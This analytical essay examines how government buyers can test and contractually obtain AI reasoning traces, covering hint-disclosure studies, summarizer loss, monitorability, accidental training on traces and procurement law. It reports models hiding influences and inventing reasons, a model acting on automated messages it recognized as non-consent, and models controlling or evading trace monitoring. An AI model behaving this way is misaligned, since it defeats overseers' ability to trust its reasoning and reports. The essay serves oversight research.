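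*Resampling* measures the effect of a single passage. The tester keeps the trace up to and including a chosen sentence, lets the model complete it many times, and counts the answers. Then the tester removes or rewrites the sentence and repeats the process. If 80 of 100 continuations conclude "evasion" with the sentence about the tanker and only 35 do without it, the sentence strongly affected the conclusion. Repeating the whole request shows how much the answer varies but not which passage was responsible.

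These three tests show only whether a trace affects the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still contain a wrong derivation. If a model still gives the right answer after truncation, the question may simply have been easy.

No ordinary Claude customer can run any of the three. Anthropic requires customers to return the latest series of thinking blocks without edits or partial deletions. If a customer types text into an empty thinking field, the server ignores it and uses the encrypted original. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply, so customers can't use that method to make the model continue from given text. A token limit can't replace truncation, because the response stops at the limit.

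A government that received raw traces as files would face the same obstacle. It could paste an edited trace into a new question, but the model would treat the text as something a user had written. To reach level 4, the government needs the vendor to provide a test interface in which the model continues from altered reasoning. The vendor could do that without handing over the weights, so a government that wants these tests should ask for the interface separately.

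On some models, including Claude Opus 5 at most effort settings, customers can do a crude version of truncation by switching thinking off. Comparing answers with and without thinking shows whether it makes a difference on their own questions. Other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, don't let customers switch thinking off.

Level 5 can add information even when a tester already has a readable trace. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) compares ways of detecting when gpt-oss-20b, acting as an agent, is about to leak a secret. It scores each detector by the chance that it ranks a leaking case above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 1,995 cases, a small classifier that read the activations during the model's reasoning scored 0.93. Two language models that read the text of the same reasoning scored 0.60 and 0.36. The comparison favors the classifier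 because it was trained for the task and the two language models were not. A stronger language model might also have found more in the text.

Li, Ma and colleagues found no such advantage when they tried to detect whether particular steps were present in a model's analysis of code. Classifiers given only the text did about as well as those given activations. Which kind of access helps seems to depend on the property being tested. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) likewise found that detecting reliance on hints depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in readable text. Only level 5 permits intervening in the computation itself. When Li, Ma and colleagues neutralized one component of the activations, linked to identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of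 59 cases. Neutralizing random components changed the verdict in 5 to 11 cases.

### A planted-hint result from summaries

Suppose a buyer with level 2 access runs a planted-hint test and looks for the hint in the summaries. Considering only the cases where the hint changed the answer, let

- *d* be the share of raw traces that disclose the hint,
- *r* be the share of those disclosures that the summary keeps, and
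- *f* be the share of non-disclosing traces whose summary wrongly reports a disclosure.

A summary can mention the hint in two ways. Either the trace disclosed it and the summary kept the disclosure, which happens in a share *d·r* of cases, or the trace did not disclose it and the summary reports it anyway, which happens in a share (1 − *d*)·*f*. The buyer observes the sum:

*o* = *d·r* + (1 − *d*)·*f*

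This is one equation with three unknowns. If the buyer finds the hint in 280 of 1,000 summaries, so that *o* is 28 percent, all of the following situations fit:

| Traces that disclose (*d*) | Disclosures kept (*r*) | False reports (*f*) | Summaries that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 100% | 0% | 280 |
| 40% | 70% | 0% | 280 |
| 80% | 35% | 0% | 280 |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 200 correct and 80 false |

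In the first row, the model rarely discloses what influenced it and the summarizer is perfect. In the third, the model usually discloses the hint, but the summarizer drops most of what the model wrote. A buyer who sees only the summaries cannot tell an unfaithful model from a lossy summarizer, and the two need different remedies. A vendor can replace a lossy summarizer without changing the model, but a better summarizer won't make an unfaithful model disclose its influences.

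Comparisons between vendors have the same problem. One vendor's model may disclose the hint in 80 percent of its traces, with a summarizer that keeps 35 percent of those disclosures, while another's discloses it in 40 percent, with a summarizer that keeps them all. The first vendor's summaries would then mention the hint in 28 percent of cases and the second's in 40 percent, so the second model would look better even though it discloses the hint half as often.

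A high disclosure rate in the summaries is easier to interpret than a low one. When *f* is zero, the summarizer can omit disclosures but not add them, so *d* is at least as high as *o*. If 90 percent of summaries mention the hint and false reports are rare, the buyer can conclude, without seeing any traces, that roughly 90 percent or more of them disclose it. If only 28 percent of summaries mention the hint, the share of traces that disclose it could be anywhere from roughly 28 to 100 percent.

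The buyer can roughly estimate *f* from control runs, in which nobody called the ship a suspected smuggler, so a summary that mentions such a description is wrong. This estimate may be too low, because a summarizer that also sees the question could take the phrase from there and attribute it to the reasoning. Control runs can't reveal that error because their questions don't contain the phrase.

Measuring *r* requires knowing what the summarizer received. The direct way is to compare raw traces with their summaries in a sample of cases. An evaluator lists the relevant statements in each trace, checks whether the summary keeps them, and then checks whether the trace supports the summary's statements. If 40 of 100 traces disclose the hint and the summaries of 28 of them keep it, *d* is 40 percent and *r* is 70 percent. The vendor would have to supply the trace and summary from the same run,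 because running the same question again produces a different trace.

A vendor that refuses to show any raw traces could instead let the buyer test the summarizer alone. The buyer would feed it traces from an open-weight model, with known contents, and count what it keeps and what it invents. With *r* and *f* known, and *r* larger than *f*, the equation gives *d*:

*d* = (*o* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

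With *o* at 28 percent, *r* at 70 percent and *f* at 5 percent, *d* is about 35 percent. This assumes that the summarizer treats the vendor's own traces and borrowed ones alike, which may be wrong if the models that wrote them write very differently. None of the vendors' guides describes such a test, though it would not expose any of the reasoning they want to protect.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, provides real numbers for all the terms, though for final answers and not for summaries. The study classifies 10,506 cases in which one of the 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint:

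| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Trace does not | 48 | 1,236 |

If we treat the answer as the summary, *d* is 88 percent, *r* is 37 percent and *f* is 4 percent. Someone who read only the answers would find the hint in 33 percent of cases and might conclude that these models mostly hide what influences them, even though their traces usually mention it.

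The effect is even clearer for individual models. Young's *Lie to Me* found the hint in 93.0 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's traces but none of its answers, and in 99.3 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's traces and 79.9 percent of its answers. Someone who saw only the answers would think the two models behaved very differently, although their traces mention the hint at similar rates.

Both sets of figures come from counting keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source". A long trace is more likely than a short answer to contain such a word by accident, so the true gap may be smaller. *r* would probably be higher for summaries, though by an unknown amount, because summaries, unlike answers, are meant to convey the trace.

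Until a buyer has measured *r*, it should describe its result as the share of summaries that mention the hint, not as the model's disclosure rate. Li, Ma and colleagues propose a reporting standard that has the same effect. It requires anyone making a claim about reasoning to state which text the evidence came from and to mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. Here, the buyer would mark the link between trace and summary as assumed.

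### What researchers have measured

An ideal study would give the same monitor or evaluator a commercial model's raw traces in one condition and the vendor's summaries of them in another, then compare how often it catches the behavior in question with each. There is no known study of this kind on current commercial models. Li, Ma and colleagues explicitly leave the gap between raw and processed traces to future work.

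Guan and colleagues come close to testing whether a summary can replace the trace. They gave monitors the trace alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of harmless cases it cleared, so a monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only the trace did significantly better than those that saw only actions and answers, and in general the monitors that saw everything did best. This is good evidence that losing the trace hurts monitoring, but it doesn't show how much of the loss a summary would make up for, because none of the three conditions used summaries. OpenAI has the traces, the summarizer and the tests, so it could add a fourth condition with little extra work, and a defense customer could reasonably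 ask for the result.

Research on chains of AI agents suggests that counting what a summary keeps can be misleading. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested models that summarized and compressed claims, each with wording about whether anyone had verified it. A monitor then approved or refused risky actions. Replacing a poor summarizer with a better one, with all else equal, raised the share of cases in which the wording survived from 59 to 98 percent, but the monitors' approval of risky actions fell by only about 10 percentage points and remained between 42 and 48 percent. When the monitor saw the warning directly, approvals were between 0 and 4 percent.

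The better summaries often turned the claim into a confident main clause and moved the caveat to the end. In the ship example, "possibly owned by a sanctioned firm, unconfirmed" might become "A sanctioned firm owns the ship, although this is unconfirmed". That summary would get full marks on a keyword count. An evaluator who compares summaries with traces should therefore also record how strongly each text states a claim. The panel was small and the size of the 10-point drop is uncertain, but a small panel can't explain the gap between about 45 percent and almost zero.

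### Changes of summarizer, empty summaries and token counts

The same experiment shows how much a new summarizer alone can change a test result. If a model discloses a hint in 40 percent of its traces, a summarizer that keeps 59 percent of disclosures gives an observed rate of 24 percent, and one that keeps 98 percent gives 39 percent. A buyer who tested before and after a switch from the first summarizer to the second would see a large improvement even though the model was the same. The reverse switch would look like a decline, and a change in the summarizer could also cancel out a real change in the model.

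Vendors do make such changes. AWS warns on its January 2026 page that "the prompt provided to the summarizer model is subject to change", so the summaries can change even if both models stay the same. Customers who move from an older Claude model to a recent one also lose the detailed opening lines, so mentions of a hint that tend to come early in the reasoning may disappear from the summaries for that reason alone.

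Repeating a fixed set of test questions will show that something has changed but not what. The vendor can find out by running the old and new summarizers on the same saved traces. If the results differ, earlier tests based on summaries no longer describe the current product. A buyer who relies on such tests should ask the vendor to report every change to the summarizer or its prompt and to include this comparison.

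Some summaries are empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had OpenAI models assess 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompt settings. OpenAI billed an average of between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, more than the visible answers used, but the summary was empty in 50, 20 or 7 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The study excluded the summaries from its evaluation because they offered "nothing reliable to score".

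An empty summary counts as a lost disclosure in the equation above. If half the summaries are empty at random, *r* cannot be much above 50 percent, and an observed rate of 28 percent would mean that at least 56 percent of the traces disclose the hint, assuming no false reports. A tester should report empty summaries separately so that nobody takes them to mean that the trace didn't disclose the hint.

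In these cases, too, the bill gives only the approximate length of the hidden text. Three thousand tokens might contain a careful check of every record, or one mistaken idea that the model pursued at length and then dropped. Longer reasoning is not a sign of more honest reasoning either. Across his 12 models, Young found no consistent relationship between trace length and how often traces disclosed hints. At most, a buyer can track token counts on a fixed set of questions. If the typical count falls from 3,000 to 800 overnight, something in the product has changed, and the buyer can ask what it was.

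### What answers and summaries can do

For many purchases, the most important tests need no trace because they check the answers the operator will rely on. If a department has 200 past transponder gaps with known causes, it can give them to the model and count the correct answers. It can also change the ship's flag or the order of the evidence and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

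A trace may also add nothing to a particular test. In an experiment by Li, Ma and colleagues, a monitor had to detect which answers had changed because of an appeal to authority. Given the trace and the correct answer, the monitor classified all 22 cases correctly, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Before paying for raw traces, a buyer should check whether its test works as well without them.

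Summaries help operators find mistakes. If a summary of the ship analysis mentions ownership records from 2019, an analyst who knows the ship was sold in 2023 can reject the conclusion immediately. The error is useful to know about even if the summary omits much else, and the analyst doesn't need to know whether the model or the summarizer introduced it.

Shorter text can be better for catching problems. Aether's *Extract-and-Evaluate Monitoring Can Significantly Enhance CoT Monitor Performance (Research Note)* reports that a monitor did substantially better when it extracted relevant passages from a trace and then judged those than when it judged the whole trace. However, Aether's monitor had the full trace and chose passages relevant to a particular suspicion, while a vendor's summarizer has no information about what the buyer will later want to find.

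Buyers can also check part of a summary without the vendor's help. When a model searches a government database, the request usually passes through the customer's own software, which can log it. If the summary mentions a comparison with the ship's earlier voyages and the log contains no such search, the analyst knows something is wrong, unless the question already included those voyages. The analyst can also use the log to find searches that the summary omits. But an evaluator has to read the raw trace to learn how the model weighed the records it found, or whether a false statement began in the trace or in the summary.

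## How far a complete raw trace can be trusted

Suppose the vendor relents and gives the evaluator all twelve pages of the ship trace, uncut. She can see how the model weighed the ownership records and why it dropped the tanker explanation. But the trace won't show an influence that the model never wrote down, such as the phrase "suspected smuggler". Studies have found that models leave out such influences anywhere from almost never to most of the time.

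### Planted hints in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the planted-hint test whose design Young later reused. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Rewarding the models for correct outcomes raised disclosure a little, then stopped helping.

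Those models are old now, and 25 percent was never a property of reasoning models in general. Young's 12 open-weight models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 did the judging. Sonnet had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched each trace for telltale phrases, such as one about what the professor believes, counted any match as disclosure, and passed the rest to a panel of three models. Seven of the 12 show how much the choice matters:

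| Model | Developer | Disclosure, Sonnet judge | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | Ai2 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 39.7% | 37.1% |

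Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. Size has little effect on disclosure, and Young concludes that training method and model family predict it better. But the 12 models come from nine families, so the study can't reliably separate the effect of a family from that of its individual models. The two DeepSeek models are 15 points apart, which makes the developer's name a poor predictor of disclosure.

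DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36 points higher in Young's study than in Anthropic's. Young's suggested explanations are that his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader criterion, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. The gap is a reason for caution about writing a minimum disclosure rate into a purchase contract, since the rate depends heavily on who measures it and how.

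The kind of hint made a large difference too:

| Hint in the question | Influential cases | Sonnet judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags beside the question contain it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

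In the second row, nearly every trace mentions the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as relying on him. A trace could mention the professor's view, present its analysis as independent and then reach his answer. Such a trace would reassure an evaluator who searched for the word "professor". Some of the difference may be the judges' error, because Young checked the two methods against each other and not against human labels.

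Models seem more likely to mention an influence that looks improper. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarizes, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A defense buyer needs the opposite, because an analyst's question is unlikely to include a stolen answer key but will often include a superior's opinion or the model's own earlier assessment.

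### Reasoning placed in the trace

A planted hint sits in the question. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran the test in reverse and put the influence in the trace itself:

1. Ask the model for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Nearly every list includes Einstein.
2. Ask again, with a sentence at the start of the trace telling the model to leave Einstein out and giving a reason. The model carries on as if it had written the sentence.
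3. Check whether Einstein has gone.
4. Ask the model why it didn't mention him.

The reason was either extreme (the model hates humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name). Three open-weight models each answered 50 such questions 100 times without an inserted sentence, 100 times with an extreme reason, and 100 times with a plausible one, which gave 45,000 lists. The researchers then asked 30,000 follow-up questions.

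| Model | Lists with the expected item: no insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Replies that disclose the extreme reason | Replies that disclose the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When the models didn't disclose the reason, they usually made up another, for instance that they had wanted a variety of scientific fields. The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low, because the averages seem to include runs in which the item stayed on the list and there was nothing to disclose. Without those runs, its 35.3 percent rate could be as high as 63 percent. The Qwen figures would barely change.

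Despite the paper's title, this result mostly casts doubt on interviewing a model afterward, not on reading its trace. The planted sentence was in the trace in plain words, so anyone with the raw text would have caught it every time. It also changed the lists, which is good evidence that what a model writes in its trace affects what it does. A department that has only the answer and asks the model to explain it is in the same position as the person who asked about Einstein. Hao and colleagues could not include closed commercial models.

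### Faithfulness against monitorability

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) takes the most general skeptical view, that reasoning takes place in the model's activations as they develop and the written trace is only a partial interface to it. In some of the experiments Wang cites, researchers could tell from the activations whether an answer would be right before the model had written the relevant text. In others, adjusting a few internal features improved the model's reasoning with no written steps. Li, Damianou and colleagues provide similar evidence, having found that an error inserted into a trace had little lasting effect in easy cases. If Wang is right, an evaluator would be wrong to read the ship trace as the reasons for the answer.

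Wang offers this as a default hypothesis and admits that many experiments also changed how much computation the model did. Some omissions are hard to explain away, though. Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts without writing so in its trace, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. An evaluator would want to know that, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

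Defenders of traces concede that they are incomplete and make more modest claims for them. Baker and colleagues, whose monitor caught a model cheating, granted that traces might omit significant parts of the reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also caught many instances of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

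OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, gives a reason to expect such results. Training rewards whatever reasoning leads to a good final answer, and if the company leaves the content of the trace alone, the model has no incentive to disguise it. Together with a point that Wang accepts, about tasks that need explicit steps, this gives an argument for monitorability:

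1. Some tasks are too long for the model to complete without writing down intermediate steps.
2. In those tasks, the written steps have to contain the substance of the work.
3. Seriously harmful conduct, such as a break-in that crosses several computer systems, is usually a task of this kind.
4. Therefore, a reader of the trace has a good chance of noticing it.

Planted hints barely test this argument. A model can prefer the answer a professor prefers without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write anything down. A model could score 30 percent on Young's test and still be unable to plan a complicated intrusion without writing out the plan.

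The disagreement is therefore narrower than Wang's title suggests, and mostly concerns the first and third premises. Skipping the ownership check on a ship takes no planning, and it may be the misconduct a defense office is most likely to encounter. Whether the first premise holds depends on the model, because a more capable one can do more without writing out its reasoning.

I think the defenders have the stronger case on detection and the skeptics on explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that shows what an incomplete trace can add. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission to act, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases the raw trace showed that the model had recognized the messages as automated. From the actions alone, an investigator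 might conclude that it had mistaken an automatic reply for consent.

### Which defense uses need which property

| Use | What it requires of the trace |
|---|---|
| Explaining why the model recommended boarding one particular ship | Faithfulness in that case |
| Finding out whether an agent habitually skips a required check | Monitorability across many cases |
| Investigating one incident | Monitorability is enough if the trace contains the misconduct; faithfulness if it does not |
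| Showing that a model does not do something | Monitorability with a known detection rate |
| Comparing two versions of a model | A detection rate for each version |

The first use is the hardest. In the earlier example, the phrase "suspected smuggler" accounted for about 30 of 90 "evasion" answers. If the model discloses such influences 54 percent of the time, as Young's Sonnet judge found for the professor's opinion, about 16 of those 30 traces will mention the phrase as a reason. The other 14, plus the 60 answers that didn't depend on the phrase, make 74 traces that don't mention it as a reason. For any one of those 74, the chance that the phrase decided the answer is roughly one in five, down from one in three before reading the trace. With a disclosure rate of 90 percent, it would be about one in twenty.

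Detecting a pattern is much easier. Suppose an agent skips the ownership check in 200 of 10,000 cases and writes that it is doing so in only 40 percent of those 200. A monitor that reads every trace accurately will find 80 instances, enough to show that the office has a problem but not how large it is.

Buyers are most likely to conclude too much from the fourth use. If an evaluator reads 1,000 randomly chosen traces and finds no mention of a skipped check, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of all traces mention one. But if the model writes down only half of the checks it skips, it could be skipping them in as many as 0.6 percent of traces. If nobody knows what share it writes down, she can't use the result to put an upper limit on how often the model skips the check.

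### Control over the trace and the case of GPT-6 Astra

All of this assumes that the model isn't shaping the trace for its readers. OpenAI began measuring whether models could do that in 2026 and published reassuring first results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The company gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The frontier models complied in between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of cases. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it, and in one small model, further reinforcement learning cut it by more than a factor of ten. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

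OpenAI acknowledges that following a formatting rule differs from hiding a motive. It called the test an early warning sign and promised to report the results for each new frontier model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, lists the model's decline in monitorability relative to GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important facts about the launch. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed an instruction about its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, against 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When a prompt told it to think about anything except the question, Astra filled its trace with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then gave the right answer. That trace would be complete, but it would give an evaluator no information about the answer.

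OpenAI does not yet know why this happened. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade the traces, and quite confident that the model's architecture did not cause it. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without writing anything. The earlier study had found the opposite trend in the small model's control. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve math problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That weakens the first premise of the argument for monitorability, since the model now needs to write out its reasoning on fewer tasks.

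Under ordinary conditions, when nobody asks the model to hide anything, most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter traces, and more often writes none or almost none. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap between the two models largely closed on several tests but remained on two. In one of those two, a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers while the trace offered a rationale that looked independent. The "suspected smuggler" phrase is the same kind of influence. Yet Astra's final answers on the health test acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an evaluator should read the trace and the answer together.

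Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to in tests, although OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. It has also said that it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well.

A buyer who chooses a higher reasoning setting should get longer and more informative traces, at a higher price. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a log of actions is worth keeping even when the contract includes access to the trace.

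Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation for each written token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. If that happened during a five-year contract for raw traces, the department could end up with a right to text that no longer contains much of the model's reasoning.

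### Training that saw the trace

Penalizing a trace can teach a model to hide its cheating, so OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid putting strong pressure on traces. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) to clarify that it had continued not to train on the trace. Both companies have since disclosed that some of their training exposed traces to the systems that grade the model.

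| Model | What graders saw | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Traces, to an extent not stated | Unclear priorities at Anthropic, apparently |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8 percent of training episodes | A second technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of training episodes | Accident, which OpenAI found with an automated scan |

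The Anthropic rows follow *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The article takes the 8 percent figure from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. A reader's comment below the article quotes a passage, evidently Anthropic's, that limits the error to tasks using a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. If that is right, some of the affected tasks were the kind a defense headquarters would give the model. Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses that part under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

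Exposing a trace to a grader doesn't necessarily damage the trace, because the grader may ignore it. OpenAI investigated its own case and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. It found no easily measurable difference in the affected graders' scores, and its monitorability tests gave fairly constant results over the affected stages of training.

Redwood saw a draft and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said its evidence had removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still worried about rare statements. If the model wrote that it had dangerous goals in one in 1,000 of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized only those, that would be about 15 episodes in every million, far too few to show up in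 either of OpenAI's checks. Training runs are so large that even this might teach the model to stop writing such statements. He thought it was unlikely that the training had suppressed them, and put the chance at perhaps 3 percent.

The same review warns against overemphasizing accidental grading, since traces can become less informative in other ways. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and a new model may inherit habits that training gave its predecessor. Training on answers can also change the trace. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes a test for this effect that penalizes a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and checks whether the word also becomes rarer in its trace. Redwood Research guesses that this effect is a bigger reason than accidental grading that Claude models seem to put less of their reasoning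 into their traces than OpenAI's models do.

### What a buyer needs beside the trace

A vendor can tell a customer things about a trace that the customer couldn't learn by reading it. In 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR about GPT-5, and the answers increased METR's confidence that its monitoring results were not misleading. A department can't copy the questions, because METR redacted the checklist's specific language from its public report, as Lucas Sato of METR explained in an online comment.

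Trust in a raw trace depends most on whether training rewarded or penalized what the model wrote in it. A vendor's bare "no" is weak evidence, because in 2026 companies discovered that they had unintentionally exposed traces to graders. The vendor should state what share of training episodes let a grader see the trace, on what kinds of task and at what stage, and explain how it checked. Redwood Research suggests changing only the trace in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. Its review of OpenAI's investigation also proposes a figure that a buyer could request: the average difference between scores given with and without the trace, divided by the normal spread of scores. That figure would not reveal how much computing power the training used, which OpenAI treats as a trade secret.

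Every trace also needs a label with the exact model version and reasoning setting that produced it. Disclosure and monitorability can change between versions, so a test of last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. If the vendor trained the model on an earlier model's traces, the buyer also needs to know about any exposure in the earlier model's training.

Finally, the vendor has to declare whether it removed anything. Anthropic's safety systems already redact some reasoning from what customers see, and a raw trace delivered under contract might pass through a similar filter. The trace should mark each removal and give its length and the reason. The buyer can partly check for undeclared removals against the bill, since vendors charge for every token of the raw trace. If the bill shows 5,000 reasoning tokens and the delivered text contains 3,800, counted the same way, the vendor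 should explain the missing 1,200.

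## Who controls a reasoning trace under US procurement rules

Suppose the complete ship trace, labeled with its model version and reasoning setting, is stored on the vendor's server. The department's lawyers must then find a legal basis for obtaining a copy. US officials wrote the procurement rules on data and software with programs, manuals and engineering drawings in mind, and it is unsettled how those rules classify a reasoning trace.

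### Owning, receiving, using and disclosing

A dispute about who "owns" a trace may really concern any of four rights:

| Right | In the ship case |
|---|---|
| To own the trace | Hold whatever legal title exists in the text and decide what others may do with it |
| To receive it | Get a readable copy |
| To use it | Read it, compare it with the summary, keep it for a later investigation |
| To disclose it | Show it to another agency, an ally or a contractor |

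A contract can grant any of these without the others. The department could own a trace, but that would not help an investigator if the vendor had deleted it a second after the answer appeared. The department could also receive and study a trace that the vendor still owns.

Defense procurement rules treat the government's right to use data separately from the contractor's duty to deliver it, so a broad right to use a text doesn't oblige the contractor to hand it over. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* requires contracting officers who buy noncommercial products to specify which data the contractor must deliver and, as far as practicable, to have the contractor price each item separately.

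The same document describes "limited rights" in technical data, which let the government use the data internally but generally require the owner's written permission for release outside the government. An exception covers support contractors who help manage a program, unless they are affiliated with the prime contractor or its direct competitors. A model vendor worried about leaks would want similar terms, although DoD wrote this category for noncommercial products.

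Ownership may be the least useful of the four rights. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a raw trace may have no copyright holder. The vendor more plausibly has a trade secret, which is information that derives value from being secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. An evaluator who wants to know why the model dropped the tanker explanation has to receive and use the trace, but may never need to own it. The vendor has the most to lose from disclosure, so a license that allows reading and testing but restricts disclosure could satisfy both.

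### Output or technical information

The analyst's question produced the ship trace, the trace discusses the government's records, and the vendor bills the government for every token of it, so the trace looks like content generated for the customer, just as the answer does. For technical data and software, DoD defines "generated" as "first created in the performance of this contract". The ship trace fits that description, but the model's parameters do not because they existed before the contract.

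The competing classification treats the trace as technical information about commercial software. Section 12.212 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, has long required agencies to buy commercial software under the licenses that vendors customarily offer the public, provided the licenses comply with federal law and meet the agency's needs. An agency generally may not require a vendor to furnish related technical information that the vendor doesn't customarily give the public. Section 227.7202 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Defense Department's own rules, has contained much the same limit. The large American vendors do not customarily show raw traces from their hosted models, so under this classification an agency could not demand them.

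DoD's definitions don't settle how to classify a reasoning trace. Computer software includes algorithms, processes and related material that would enable someone to reproduce or recreate the software. A vendor could argue that traces are such material because they can be used to distill a model. But a distilled model is a different program, so this argument stretches the word "recreate", and a single trace about a ship would not be enough even to distill a model. Software documentation means manuals and instructions, and a trace is plainly neither. Technical data means recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature", which might cover a trace about radar design but not one about ownership records.

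The vendor has a better argument from the looser phrase in FAR 12.212, technical information *related to* the software, because raw traces can reveal something about the model's method. That is part of why vendors hide them. The department can answer that the ship trace is mainly information about a ship. If revealing something about a program's method were enough to make a text technical information about the program, many ordinary answers would qualify too.

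A raw trace is probably most similar to an error log from an ordinary program. The log contains the customer's data, but the developer designed it for its own engineers and may consider parts of it confidential. A trace can also contain both kinds of material, since the model might quote the vendor's confidential instructions somewhere in its twelve pages about the ship. It seems more accurate to classify the trace as an output with a few protected passages than as a technical secret in its entirety. The vendor would then have a reason to redact those passages but not the rest.

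Even if the software rule applies, it limits only what the government may *require*. The vendor can still agree to provide more, and may refuse or name a price. Under the codified DFARS 227.7202, a department that needs rights beyond the customary license has to negotiate for them and list them in the license. Anthropic's former invitation to ask its sales team about full thinking output could have led to such an agreement.

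How the department gets the model also matters. An agency that sends questions to a vendor's API receives no program and may be buying a commercial service, and software license rules don't fit services well. A model installed on the department's own network looks much more like licensed software.

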